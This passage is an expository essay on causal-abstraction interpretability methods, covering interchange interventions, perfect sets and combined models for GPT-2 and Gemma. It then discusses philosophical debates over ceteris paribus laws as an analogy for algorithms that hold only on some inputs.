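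Even when many interventions are effective, a location that stores something else can pass the test. In the 2020 task, suppose a location holds BERT's final answer and not the relation between the nouns. Among examples without "not", the final answer depends only on that relation, so swapping one has the same effect as swapping the other. All 1,476 of these examples would form a perfect set, with both relations present and many effective pairs. The 1,202 negated examples would form another. Only a set that mixes negated and non-negated examples can distinguish the relation from the final answer, and the researchers' rule did not require a mix.

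This kind of coincidence also occurs in trained networks. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter is a comparison between two input symbols. They deliberately tested an algorithm whose only variable was the final answer, at a location in the seventh layer where it scored 0.78. The best set of inputs consisted mostly of those on which "A and B" is false. On those inputs the final answer equals C, so a location that stores only C gives the same results as one that stores the final answer.

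The researchers rightly added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the search, and they eventually recovered the full structure of the formula. If they had offered the set as support for the original claim, they would have misdescribed what the location stores. On the remaining inputs, "A and B" is true, so the final answer is always true. The interventions succeed there too, but none of them should change the answer.

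Li and colleagues found something similar when they looked for where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. Interventions at their best location succeeded in only 14.3 percent of cases overall, but in about 98 percent when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer unchanged, so by the standard of 2020 these sets would be vacuous. The researchers took them as a sign that the location does not represent language in general.

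A perfect or nearly perfect set is more convincing when its inputs have a simple description and its interventions change the output. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, ten short statements about people filling containers, and then asked about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24 percent of the pairs were joined, but the best set consisted mainly of questions about the first three statements and the last one. As the hypothesis predicts, moving the model's activity from a question about one of these statements to a question about another changed the answer. They also trained a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the set, which would be impossible if membership were an accident of the sample.

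A better test of whether a set is large enough would repeat the whole search, including the choice of location, on a network that should not implement the algorithm. The 2021 study used an LSTM for this, although it differs from BERT in many other ways. Geiger and colleagues also used a BERT model without the additional training, which is a closer comparison because it has the same architecture and the same number of locations to search. Testing rival algorithms is also useful because it shows how large a set the same network yields for a slightly wrong description.

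### An adder that stops at 20

A perfect set can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. One example is a network that takes three digits x, y and z, stores x + y at one location and z at another, and outputs min(x + y + z, 20). The proposed algorithm computes S1 = x + y and then adds z, with no upper limit.

Of the thousand possible inputs, 84 have a sum above 20, so the network agrees with the algorithm on the other 916. Its interchange accuracy for S1 is also 91.6 percent. Each intervention combines x + y from the source with z from the base, and across all million pairs these combinations occur in the same proportions as in ordinary inputs.

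The largest perfect set, however, has only 720 inputs. The network correctly adds (9, 9, 1) to get 19 and (1, 2, 9) to get 12. But when (1, 2, 9) is the base and S1 comes from (9, 9, 1), the algorithm gives 18 + 9 = 27 while the network gives 20, so the two inputs can't both belong to a perfect set.

In a perfect set, the largest value of x + y and the largest value of z can add up to at most 20. If z can be any digit, x + y can be at most 11. Of the 100 pairs of x and y, 72 meet this condition, and each can be combined with ten values of z, giving 720 inputs. If z is at most 8, x + y can be up to 12, and the set has 79 × 9 = 711 inputs. Stricter limits on z give smaller sets.

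The search thus leaves out 196 inputs on which the network does exactly what the algorithm describes. Whether an input belongs to a perfect set depends on the other inputs in the set. For example, (9, 9, 1) does belong to a smaller perfect set, the 300 inputs where z is at most 2.

A largest set of 720 is still far above chance, since joining pairs at random at the observed rate of about 84 percent would give a largest set of about 46. The search therefore shows that the failures have a pattern, but the largest set is a poor description of it. A researcher who reported that set would conclude that the algorithm holds when x + y is at most 11. With a few more inputs of another kind in the sample, the same researcher might conclude that it holds when x + y is at most 12 and z is at most 8. Both descriptions miss the true condition, which is that S1 + z is at most 20 after the intervention.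 No choice of inputs can express that condition, because it concerns the combination that the intervention creates.

An algorithm that caps the sum at 20 as its last step matches this network on every intervention, so no inputs need to be left out. When no single correction of this kind is available, a researcher can divide the inputs among several algorithms, as Pîslar and colleagues do.

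## Assigning different inputs to different algorithms

No single algorithm matches the middle layers of a GPT-2 model that adds three numbers, except one that stores only the total. Pîslar and colleagues therefore propose using several algorithms, each for a different group of inputs. If none of these algorithms describes the network well on an input, they assign that input to a trivial model, which implies nothing about what happens inside the network.

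The model has twelve layers, and its inputs are three numbers from 1 to 10. The researchers wrote down seven algorithms for x + y + z, each with one intermediate variable, which is one of the three numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. For every algorithm and layer, they used distributed alignment search to look for directions that carry the variable.

Up to the fourth layer, the algorithms that store a single number match well, so the network has not yet started to add. At layer 11, only the algorithm that stores the total matches. Between these layers, the scores change gradually, and x + y scores higher than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and so can use x but not z while it processes y. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a middle layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

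### Combined models and the trivial model

A combined model starts from algorithms that share their inputs and outputs but have different intermediate variables. The researcher divides the inputs into parts that do not overlap, Δ1 to Δk, one for each algorithm. If algorithm j computes its variable P_j by the function f_j, the combined model computes it as

$$P_j = \begin{cases} f_j(x, y, z) & \text{if } (x, y, z) \in \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

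where ∅ means that the variable has no value. The output then follows the rule of the one algorithm that is active.

Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this with a split by the size of x. If x is at most 3, the model adds x and y first. If x is between 4 and 6, it adds y and z first, and for larger x it computes the total in one step. On (2, 5, 4), the variable for x + y is 7 and the output is 7 + 4 = 11. On (5, 5, 4), the variable for y + z is 9 and the output is 5 + 9 = 14.

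The algorithm that computes the total in one step is the trivial model. If an experimenter replaces a whole layer of the base run with the same layer from the source run, the network outputs the source's total, because the later layers depend only on this layer. The trivial model predicts the same output, so any network that adds correctly passes at every layer, however it computes the total. In GPT-2, 256 directions were enough for a perfect score at all twelve layers, including the early ones where the network still holds the three numbers separately.

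A perfect score is thus always available, and the researchers measure what a hypothesis gives up to get it. They define its strength as the share of inputs not left to the trivial model:

$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{trivial}}|}{|\text{all inputs}|}$$

Faithfulness is measured by interchange accuracy. If a researcher assigns every input to the trivial model, faithfulness is 100 percent and strength is zero. Assigning every input to the algorithm that stores x + y gives full strength, but faithfulness is then that algorithm's own interchange accuracy. Between these extremes, the researcher sets a minimum faithfulness λ and looks for the assignment with the greatest strength that meets it.

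However, strength measures how many inputs an algorithm covers, not how informative the algorithm is about them. For example, the algorithm that stores only x can cover all the inputs with a high score in the first layer, but this shows only that x is still available there.

### Building the parts

For each algorithm, the researchers draw an evaluation graph, similar to the one used to search for perfect sets. The line between two inputs has weight 1 if the interventions succeed in both directions, 0.5 if in only one, and 0 if in neither. The average weight over all pairs is the algorithm's interchange accuracy, not counting interventions that swap an input with itself.

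A greedy procedure then builds the parts:

1. For each algorithm, it sorts the unassigned inputs by how well they are connected in that algorithm's graph.
2. It goes down the list and adds each input that keeps the average weight within the group at λ or above.
3. It gives the largest group to the corresponding algorithm, removes those inputs from all the graphs and starts again.
4. When no algorithm can take any more inputs, the rest go to the trivial model.

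Pîslar and colleagues give an example with eight inputs, two algorithms and λ = 0.4. The better algorithm has an average weight of 8/28, or 0.29, over all the inputs. The procedure finds five inputs over which its average weight is 0.45. The other algorithm's graph has no lines between the remaining three inputs, so the procedure assigns them to the trivial model. The strength is therefore 5/8.

Because λ is a threshold on an average, a group can now include a few failures, which was impossible when researchers searched for the largest perfect set. But those failures can all involve the same inputs. If 95 inputs form a perfect group, the procedure could add five more for which every intervention fails, and the average would still be 0.902. At λ = 0.9, those five inputs would count towards strength even though the algorithm describes none of them.

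### Sums and Boolean formulas

For the sums, the researchers analysed layer 7 and all 1,000 inputs, at four values of the threshold λ from 0.8 to 1. At the high thresholds, pairs of algorithms covered more inputs than either algorithm alone. One such pair stores z for some inputs and y + z for others. The combination of all the algorithms covered the most. At λ = 0.8, single algorithms and combinations covered about the same number of inputs.

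The second task was to evaluate formulas such as "not ((not X) and Y)", where X and Y are true or false. Each formula has an "and" or an "or" in the middle and three places where a "not" may appear, which makes 64 inputs when combined with the possible values of X and Y. GPT-2 again learned the task perfectly. One possible algorithm evaluates the inside of the brackets and then applies the outer "not". Another uses De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inside the brackets, swapping "and" and "or". The researchers again tested algorithms with one variable each, this time at layer 10.

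With no failures allowed, single algorithms covered at most half of the inputs. Combining the algorithm that stores X with one that stores X′, the value of X after its own "not", raised coverage to 75 percent. Coverage reached 88 percent with a different pair, an algorithm that stores whether X has a "not" in front of it and one that stores V, the value of X after both its own "not" and the outer one.

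At a threshold of 0.8, each algorithm already covered all 64 inputs, so combining them could not increase coverage. This also means that each algorithm scored at least 80 percent overall. That minimum is only slightly above the roughly 75 percent that a location with no effect on the output would score for X, X′ or V. The variable has the same value in base and source half of the time, and when the values differ, the difference does not change the formula's output in half of the cases.

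### What a location with no effect could cover

The same comparison changes how to interpret the coverage figures, because a location that does nothing can reach 75 percent coverage. At such a location, the 32 inputs in which X is true form a perfect part for the algorithm that stores X, because swapping X among them should change no output. X is false in the other 32 inputs, but X′ is true in 16 of them, and those 16 form a second perfect part for the algorithm that stores X′. Together the two parts cover 48 of the 64 inputs.

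| Share of the 64 inputs covered without failures | One algorithm | Two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, X and X′ | at most 50% | 75% |
| GPT-2, the "not" before X and V | under 50% | 88% |
| A location with no effect, either pair | 50% | 75% |

The first combination therefore does no better than a location that does nothing. GPT-2's locations may still be active, since the combination's parts may contain many interventions that change the output. But unlike the earlier searches for perfect sets, this method doesn't require any such interventions, so the coverage figure alone can't show whether the locations are active. The 88 percent result is better evidence that they are, because it corresponds to 56 inputs, eight more than two parts could cover if no intervention inside them changed the output.

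The sums are a harder test because only 100 of the 1,000 inputs share any given value of x, so one part at a location with no effect would cover only 10 percent of the inputs. But ten such parts, one for each value of x, would cover every input with perfect faithfulness. A combined model with enough parts can therefore fit any network that gives the right answers. We can guard against this by using few algorithms, giving each only one part, and requiring interventions within each part to change the output.

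### The parts as lists of inputs

The researchers found and scored the parts on the same evaluation graphs. The procedure accepts a group only if its average is at least λ, so the combined model is certain to reach the chosen faithfulness, and only its strength could have turned out badly. In the Boolean task, they also trained the alignment maps on 4,096 pairs, which is the number of ordered pairs that 64 inputs allow. The published experiments include no test on inputs that weren't used to build the parts. One safeguard is that they trained each map once for its algorithm and did not adjust it to fit the part.

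The score also leaves out every intervention whose base and source lie in different parts. The definition gives little guidance on these. The variable has no value on a source from another part, so the experimenter has nothing to insert. With parts of 32 and 16 inputs, a combined model covers 75 percent of the 64 inputs but only 31 percent of the base-source pairs. A single part of 48 inputs would contain 56 percent of the pairs.

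The parts that the procedure finds are also only lists of inputs. The split by the size of x was an illustration, and Pîslar and colleagues do not describe the actual parts in terms of the numbers or formulas in them. Without such a description, the combined model does not determine which algorithm a new input would use. The lists for the sums contain every possible input, but they do not explain why the network would treat (4, 7, 2) differently from (4, 7, 3).

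Li and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the earlier one, added this step. They tested how Gemma-2-2B finds a statement in a list. A rule based only on the statement's position selected new inputs with an interchange accuracy of 90 percent, and a classifier that used features of the model's internal activity reached 98 percent. The classifier describes the part more accurately, but a person cannot apply it without running the model.

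### Evidence that networks mix methods

A combined model assumes that each input uses one algorithm, but research on arithmetic suggests that large models often use several methods at once. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four language models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found neurons that respond to simple patterns and raise the probability of matching answers. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The researchers could sort 91 percent of the most important neurons for each operation into such types.

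Switching off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems with the matching pattern by 29 points on average, from 95 percent, and lowered it less on other problems. So different inputs depend on different neurons. But most of the accuracy survived, partly because each problem matches several patterns and the remaining neurons still favour the right answer. The parts of a combined model cannot overlap in this way.

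A model might plausibly use different algorithms for sums with and without a carry, since a carry makes one digit of the answer depend on the digits to its right. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested this by moving activity from 347 + 415, where the units produce a carry, into 347 + 231, where they do not. It concludes that the same mechanisms, one for each digit position, handle both kinds of sum. How a model handles carries also depends on its training. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained on suitably formatted multiplication examples did learn an explicit representation of the carry. The paper argues that this is consistent with the work on heuristics, because the training data of large general models never required them to handle carries systematically. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified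 account of how LLMs do arithmetic.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups examples by which components matter for them, and finds some evidence that examples of the same task can rely on different mechanisms. The groups depend on the researcher's choice of distance measure and number of clusters, so the boundaries may partly reflect those choices.

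*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives the most direct test of a combined model. It studies how language models answer questions about lists of pairs. Suppose the base prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copy activity from the source run into the base run. If that activity carries the position of the pair, the model should answer "jam". If it carries Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", and if it carries a pointer to the source's answer, "pie". If it has no effect, the answer stays "tea". Each hypothesis predicts a different word, so no answer can support two of them.

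When the list had twenty groups, position alone decided the answer at the beginning and end. It accounted for only about 20 percent of answers in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. The researchers followed Pîslar and colleagues in combining the algorithms, but took a weighted sum of their effects instead of choosing one algorithm for each input. They fitted this model to 70 percent of the data and tested it on separate data. For Gemma-2-2B, the model's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the network's, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model using only position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 of a uniform guess. The fit is impressive for a model with only 44 adjustable numbers, but each target was an average over 150 interventions, which hides variation between individual prompts.

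The weights depend on the question. When the question was about the first item in a group of three, leaving out the name mechanism hardly reduced the similarity, but leaving out the pointer reduced it to 0.69. For the last item, the name mechanism mattered more. This difference between inputs can be described, but the model changes how much each mechanism contributes rather than switching cleanly from one to the other.

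### How to recognise a real switch

To show that a network switches between two algorithms, a researcher needs interventions for which the algorithms predict different outputs. Suppose the network computes x + y + z, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 9) as the source. If a location holds x + y, copying its activity from the source run into the base run should produce 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds y + z, the result should be 1 + 14 = 15. A network that switches would match the first algorithm on one set of inputs and the second on another, and the researcher must fix the rule that separates the sets before testing.

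Many of the algorithms for the sums don't compete in this way. A layer that stores x + y in one place and z in another fits both the algorithm for x + y and the algorithm for z on every input. If the procedure assigns some inputs to one algorithm and some to the other, the assignment may reflect only noise in the alignment maps. Even if the network does treat the inputs differently, the difference may be one of timing. For example, the network could add x and y first on every input, but finish by layer 7 on only some of them.

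A network that switches between methods must also carry some signal that determines which one it uses. Changing this signal while leaving the rest of the network's activity unchanged should change the method. In a combined model, the input selects the algorithm directly, so the researcher has to add an internal variable for this choice before running the test.

Li and colleagues added "A and B" as a variable to the algorithm for "(A and B) or C". Before that, interventions had worked well within each of two parts of the inputs but badly between them, as if GPT-2 used a different method for each part. The new variable almost perfectly matched a location in GPT-2, and with it one algorithm describes both parts.

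## Why hedged laws are accused of being empty

Philosophers of science were arguing about laws that hold only under favourable conditions long before anyone limited an algorithm to the inputs on which it fits. Economists expect the price of a product to rise when demand grows and supply stays the same. The price may not rise after a natural disaster, during an outbreak of irrational behaviour, or when sellers haven't noticed the extra demand, so economists add "other things being equal" (*ceteris paribus*). Biologists and psychologists hedge many of their generalisations in the same way, and still use them to explain and predict. Philosophers dispute whether a hedged law makes any claim that could turn out to be false.

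### False or trivial

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, use the price law to explain a dilemma that the philosopher Marc Lange had formulated a few years earlier. Let F stand for a rise in demand with constant supply, and G for a rise in price. Read strictly, the law is

$$\forall x\,(Fx \rightarrow Gx)$$

and a single exception makes it false. Adding "unless there is a natural disaster" removes one kind of exception and leaves the rest, and the list of possible interferences has no end. An economist can exclude them all at once by adding "unless something interferes". But if "something interferes" means only that the price did not rise, the law becomes

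$$\forall x\,(Fx \rightarrow (Gx \lor \lnot Gx))$$

This is true in every possible economy, because the price either rises or doesn't.

The second formula follows only if "interferes" has no meaning apart from the law's failure. Defenders of hedged laws therefore have to give the word an independent meaning without listing every possible interference.

### What the clause can require

"Other things being equal" covers at least two requirements. Schurz (2002), in *Ceteris paribus laws*, calls a clause comparative if the other factors must stay the same, and exclusive if disturbing factors must be absent. The claim that more alcohol in a driver's blood raises the risk of an accident is comparative, since it concerns two situations that differ in the alcohol and agree in everything that does not depend on it. The claim that planets move in ellipses is exclusive, because even a constant pull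 from another body would distort the ellipse. The price law is both, because supply must stay constant and there must be no government price cap.

Researchers can test a comparative claim without knowing what the other factors are. They randomly divide a sample into two groups and raise the first factor in only one of them. The groups are otherwise alike, apart from chance differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) points out that the result strongly confirms the law only for the population from which the sample came. Most comparative laws also have limits, so they contain an exclusive clause.

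Schurz's *Ceteris Paribus and Ceteris Rectis Laws* distinguishes the two kinds by their logical form. A law that holds "others being equal" covers every setting of the other factors, as long as those factors stay fixed. A law that holds "others being right" is much easier to satisfy, because it requires only that some suitable setting exists.

Exclusive clauses can be definite or indefinite. A definite clause stands for conditions that the speaker could list but doesn't bother to. Lange had argued that nobody could finish the list for the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature. Nobody can be hammering on the end of the bar, there can't be a rigid case around four of its six sides, and so on. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, reply that a single condition from physics covers all these cases, which is that there are no external stresses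 on the bar's surface. Whether a clause is indefinite can therefore depend on the vocabulary available. No one has found a similar condition for "birds can fly" that covers broken wings and anything else that could keep a bird on the ground. The charge of emptiness is aimed at indefinite exclusive clauses like this one.

Even when its hedging clause is definite, a law may describe nothing that happens. In *All Else Being Equal*, Lipton (1999) notes that no planet moves in an ellipse, because other planets pull on it too.

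### Completers

The philosopher Jerry Fodor wanted to defend psychological laws, such as the law that people try to do what they believe will get them what they want. Psychologists cannot list all the exceptions in psychological terms, because some are caused by events such as strokes, which are not beliefs or desires. Fodor expected that a more basic science, such as neurology, could describe the missing conditions.

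A mental state can correspond to many physical states, which Fodor called its realisers. A condition is a completer for a realiser and an outcome if the condition and the realiser together guarantee the outcome, but neither does so alone. On the simplest proposal, a hedged law is true when every realiser of its antecedent has a completer. Stephen Schiffer objected that some realisers probably have none. Fodor then allowed a realiser to lack a completer for one law if it had completers for many other laws about the same mental state.

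Fodor's revised definition counts some absurd laws as true. Michael Mott's example is that, other things being equal, thirsty people eat salt. The brain states that realise thirst presumably have no completers for eating salt, but they have completers for many genuine laws about thirst, so the salt law satisfies the definition. Arnold Silverberg proposed requiring that sufficiently many realisers also have completers for the law in question. Earman and Roberts agree that this rules out the example, but they share Silverberg's worry that "sufficiently many" is as vague as "other things being equal".

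A more general problem is that completers are too easy to find. The philosopher James Woodward showed that definitions of this kind make it a law that charged particles accelerate at n metres per second squared, whatever number n is. A particle with mass m and charge q in an electric field of strength E, with no other forces acting, accelerates at

$$a = \frac{qE}{m}$$

A field of strength mn/q therefore produces an acceleration of exactly n. The field is a completer because it guarantees this acceleration when combined with the charge. The charge alone would not guarantee it, and the field alone would not either, since it does not move an uncharged particle. The same reasoning works for n = 5 and for n = 500, although no particle can accelerate at both rates at once.

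Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, suggested that the context in which scientists state a law picks out the completing condition. Earman and Roberts object that the condition might hold in hardly any of the cases the law is meant to cover. They also doubt that an economic context could pick out the physical conditions that a law without exceptions would need.

### Explaining every exception

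Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey (1995) gave up the search for a complete condition. They compared a hedged law to a cheque: anyone who asserts the law promises to explain each exception when it turns up. In the version that Earman and Roberts discuss, "other things being equal, Fs are Gs" is true and not vacuous if it meets three conditions:

1. F and G are properties that could appear in a law. This excludes artificial ones such as "grue", which applies to things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.
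2. Every F is either G or has an independent factor that explains why it is not G, perhaps with the law's help.
3. In at least one case, either the law explains why an F is G, or an independent factor explains why an F is not G.

A factor is independent if it also explains some other fact that does not depend, logically or causally, on the exception. Suppose demand for bread grows but the price stays the same. An economist who blames "hidden market resistance", with the unchanged price as the only evidence for it, has not met the second condition. An economist who blames an earthquake has met it if the earthquake explains why the price did not rise, because the earthquake also explains the collapsed bridges.

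*Other Things Being Equal*, a later statement of Pietroski's view, likewise requires that real interfering factors explain the apparent exceptions. This improves on "unless something interferes", because the economist can no longer invent an interference whenever the law fails. However, none of the three conditions requires any connection between F and G.

### Why almost any pairing passes

Earman and Roberts demonstrate the gap with the claim that spherical bodies conduct electricity, other things being equal. A bag might hold three copper balls and 97 glass ones. Being spherical and conducting electricity are both respectable scientific properties, so the claim meets the first condition. The copper balls conduct and the glass ones don't, but each glass ball's molecular structure explains why it doesn't. The same structure explains some of the ball's thermal properties, which neither follow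 from its failure to conduct nor depend on it. That meets the second condition, and any one of the glass balls meets the third. The claim therefore counts as a true hedged law, even though 97 of the 100 balls are exceptions.

Schurz proved in 2001 that this problem is general. Let G be any outcome for which there is always a deterministic cause, one that guarantees its effect, and suppose that scientists can identify these causes independently. Let F be any other property that no strict law connects with G or with the absence of G. Then "other things being equal, Fs are Gs" satisfies Pietroski and Rey. The main steps are short:

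1. Take any F that is not G. By assumption, some factor C guaranteed that it would not be G.
2. Scientists can identify C independently, so C explains something besides this exception. This meets the second condition.
3. Because C explains why this F is not G, the case also meets the third condition.

The argument doesn't depend on any connection between F and G, so it works equally well for the opposite law, that spherical bodies do not conduct electricity. The copper balls are now the exceptions, and their structure explains why they conduct. Both laws therefore satisfy Pietroski and Rey's conditions.

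The conditions still have a little content, which is why Schurz called such laws "almost" vacuous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they still imply that, among the Fs, every case of G and every case without G has an independently identifiable deterministic cause. This can be false. A radioactive caesium-137 atom has a half-life of about 30 years, so it has roughly a three-in-four chance of decaying within 60 years. When an atom survives longer, no known factor explains why. The claim that these atoms decay within 60 years therefore fails the second condition, even though it is right three times in four and the claim about spheres, which passes, is right only three times in a hundred.

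The obvious fix is to require that F be relevant to G. Earman and Roberts doubt this would help, because we seem to understand this kind of relevance through the idea of a law, so a definition of hedged laws that relied on it might be circular.

### The charge that nobody can test them

Earman and colleagues concede that a statement can be meaningful even if nobody can define the conditions under which it is true. But they consider it decisive that nobody can test a hedged law.

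Suppose the law is that Fs are Gs, other things being equal, and a scientist finds an F. The scientist can't infer that this F is G, because other things may not be equal, or even that it is probably G, because the law gives no estimate of how often other things are equal. The scientist can get a prediction by assuming that nothing is interfering in this case. If the scientist can check that assumption, they can replace the hedge with the check, and the law becomes strict. Otherwise, any test of the law depends on an untestable assumption.

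These critics argue that indirect evidence does not support a hedged law either. A study that finds F and G together in most of a population confirms a statistical claim about that population. An explanation of why some Fs are not G confirms a claim about those cases. The hedged law predicts nothing beyond these two results. For example, many white substances are safe to eat, and chemistry can explain why each of the others is not, but nobody takes this as evidence for a law that white substances are safe to eat, other things being equal.

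Earman and colleagues do not mean to belittle the sciences that use hedges. They suggest that an oncologist who says "other things being equal, smoking causes cancer" is briefly and imprecisely summarizing many precise findings, such as higher cancer rates among smokers and the effects of tobacco compounds on cells. Glymour (2002), in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, objects that two scientists with different data would then not be agreeing when both say that smoking causes cancer. This is a strong objection to the summary view, but it does not address the argument about testing. The most vulnerable step in that argument is the assumption that scientists can fully write down any condition they can check.

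### Recognising an interference without a list

Lange (2002) rejects that assumption. *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* begins with the claim that non-aristocrats did not become officers in the eighteenth-century British navy unless they had an aristocratic patron, committed fraud, showed special gallantry "or something like that". The list of exceptions is open-ended, but readers can easily imagine what would count as a counterexample.

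The same is true of the chemical law that every compound contains its elements in fixed proportions by mass. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminium atoms. Polyoxyethylene is another because its chains can have any length. A chemist who knows these two cases can defend treating a new compound, such as DNA, as an exception without first measuring whether its proportions are fixed. Some of DNA's units can replace others and its molecules vary in length, so its proportions vary for the same reasons, even though it is neither a network solid like ruby nor, strictly speaking, a polymer like polyoxyethylene.

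Lange contrasts this with a man who says he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal. After one failure, he excludes muddy tracks and leg injuries. After failing again on a dry track and in good health, he excludes races on the third Sunday in March. Nothing in his earlier exclusions supports the new one, so his claim has no definite content.

Earman and Roberts worried that a whole scientific community could quietly change what it counts as an interference whenever the data required it. They noted that astrologers also say only qualified practitioners know when the stars' influence holds. Lange answers that explicit wording does not prevent this either, since chemists could have saved a written rule by wrongly calling DNA a polymer. He is right, but a written rule makes such a change easier for outsiders to notice. Lange holds that laws express rules for drawing inferences and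 so do not describe the world. In 2002 Earman and colleagues moved closer to him and said that this view might be exactly right for hedged laws.

Such a rule is useful as long as it is reliable enough for its purpose. When scientists discovered Boyle's law, that a gas's pressure times its volume stays constant at a fixed temperature, they didn't know that the size of the molecules and the forces between them cause small deviations. Lange therefore thinks the hedge restricted the law to fairly low pressures, high temperatures and purposes that tolerate some error, rather than referring to molecular size and forces.

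### Testing in experiments and in the long run

Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, replied that scientists test hedged laws the same way they test any other law, and that the hedge is a reminder to control for all interferences, including those that no known theory describes. One of her examples is Gravity Probe B, a space experiment designed to measure the effects that general relativity predicts for a spinning gyroscope. Its designers had to remove or calculate every other influence on the gyroscope's motion. Earman and colleagues responded that the designers could use known laws about those influences to work out what to control.

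Cartwright is right that careful shielding makes a test possible. But if the shielded experiment doesn't produce the predicted result, the experimenter has to decide whether the law is false or the shielding missed something. Randomisation largely avoids this problem for comparative laws, because it balances unknown factors between the groups. Even then, the experimenter's change can have side effects. A new teaching method may do better than the old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers.

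Glymour proposes a weaker kind of test, in which an inquirer repeatedly names the conditions that currently count as normal and predicts what will happen if they hold. Suppose the claim is that water normally boils at 100 degrees Celsius. Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, so the inquirer adds "near sea level" to the conditions. Salt water boils at a higher temperature, so the inquirer adds "pure". If the predictions eventually stop failing, the inquirer has verified the claim in the limit. If the inquirer eventually predicts the opposite outcome and that prediction stops failing, the claim is false in the limit.

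No finite set of observations can establish that the last error has already happened. Glymour points out that no finite set of observations can establish any universal law, hedged or not, so the problem cannot be specific to hedged laws.

Convergence by itself is not enough to give a hedge content, because the inquirer can choose what counts as normal. Someone who keeps adding conditions until they almost never hold will make few errors but say almost nothing. Someone else might wait to see the outcome before deciding whether conditions were normal. Glymour acknowledges both possibilities and relies on ordinary scientific practice to expose them.

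### Invariance under interventions

Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock supply the relevance that Pietroski and Rey left out. They drop the hedge and ask how a generalisation behaves under interventions. A relation Y = f(X) is invariant if, for at least two values of X, Y takes the value f(X) when an intervention sets X to that value. The more values this holds for, the more invariant the relation is. An equation relating a plant's growth to water and fertiliser may hold over a wide range but fail when the plant has far too much water. It can still explain growth within that range.

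Spheres fail this test. If being round made a ball conduct electricity, some other shape would stop it. But a copper ball still conducts after someone hammers it into a cube, and a glass ball conducts in neither shape. No ball gives the predicted result for both shapes.

Requiring only two values is a weak test. Schurz showed that completer accounts also accept the law that anyone who looks to the right will see a kangaroo. In a field with a kangaroo on someone's right, making that person look right or left changes whether they see it, so the relation is invariant there, although it is useless almost everywhere else. Lange has also argued that minimal invariance is too weak to separate laws from accidents. Woodward and Hitchcock can reply that invariance comes in degrees, but a user of the law also needs to know how common the background conditions it requires are.

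### Normal conditions

Normality accounts make frequency part of what a hedged law means. In Schurz's version, "birds can fly" means that birds normally can, which implies that most birds can. This is easy to test by counting. Schurz explains that such laws are common in the life sciences because organisms have evolved mechanisms that keep them in certain states, and a species whose members were rarely in those states would not have survived.

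Wolfgang Spohn calls background conditions "normal" if they mostly hold in our small region of space and time. Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, holds for well-made springs that nobody has overstretched. Engineers used the law to build reliable spring balances, although its first users could not have listed all its conditions.

Requiring a hedged law to hold in most cases rules out some claims that would pass if exceptions only needed an independent explanation. Pietroski and Rey's approach, for example, would allow the law that there are no clouds in the sky, other things being equal, because every cloud has an independent cause. A normality account rejects this law wherever clouds are common. But a frequency requirement can also exclude too much. *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges* (Strevens 2012) gives the example "sperm fertilise eggs", which is a good generalisation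 about how a mechanism works even though it is false of nearly all sperm.

### What the hedge refers to

Strevens argues that a hedge refers to the conditions under which a particular causal mechanism works, whether or not anyone knows those conditions. In "Other things being equal, ravens are black", the mechanism is the one that naturally colours ravens. Suppose biologists find a population of grey ravens and conclude that the law is false, but decades later discover that an industrial pollutant had blocked a step in the birds' metabolism. They would say that the grey ravens had never been counterexamples, although nobody could have known this when they were found.

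The law is still not trivial, because the natural mechanism might have produced grey ravens. The claim can also be very precise. For Cepheids, a kind of star whose brightness rises and falls regularly, Strevens gives the formula

$$M = -2.81 \log P - 1.43$$

where P is the period in days and M is the absolute magnitude, a measure of true brightness. A star with a period of ten days should have a magnitude of −4.24. If a star with the same mechanism had a very different magnitude, the law would be false.

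The account depends on scientists choosing the mechanism before they deal with the exceptions. The astronomer Henrietta Leavitt found the relation between period and brightness in a group of stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy, so the law covers any stars that share that group's mechanism. Economists similarly believed that higher inflation brings lower unemployment, until both rose together in the 1970s. A mechanism with the predicted effect exists, but it works only while people's expectations about inflation stay constant. Strevens says this mechanism does not rescue the original law, because economists had meant the law to describe the actual post-war economy.

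This answers the charge of triviality better than the charge of untestability, because until scientists understand the mechanism, they may be unable to tell whether an exception refutes the law or falls outside its scope.

Kowalenko (2011), in *The epistemology of hedged laws*, connects hedged laws with multivariate regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of several factors at once. In its simplest form,

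$$Y = b_0 + b_1X_1 + b_2X_2 + e$$

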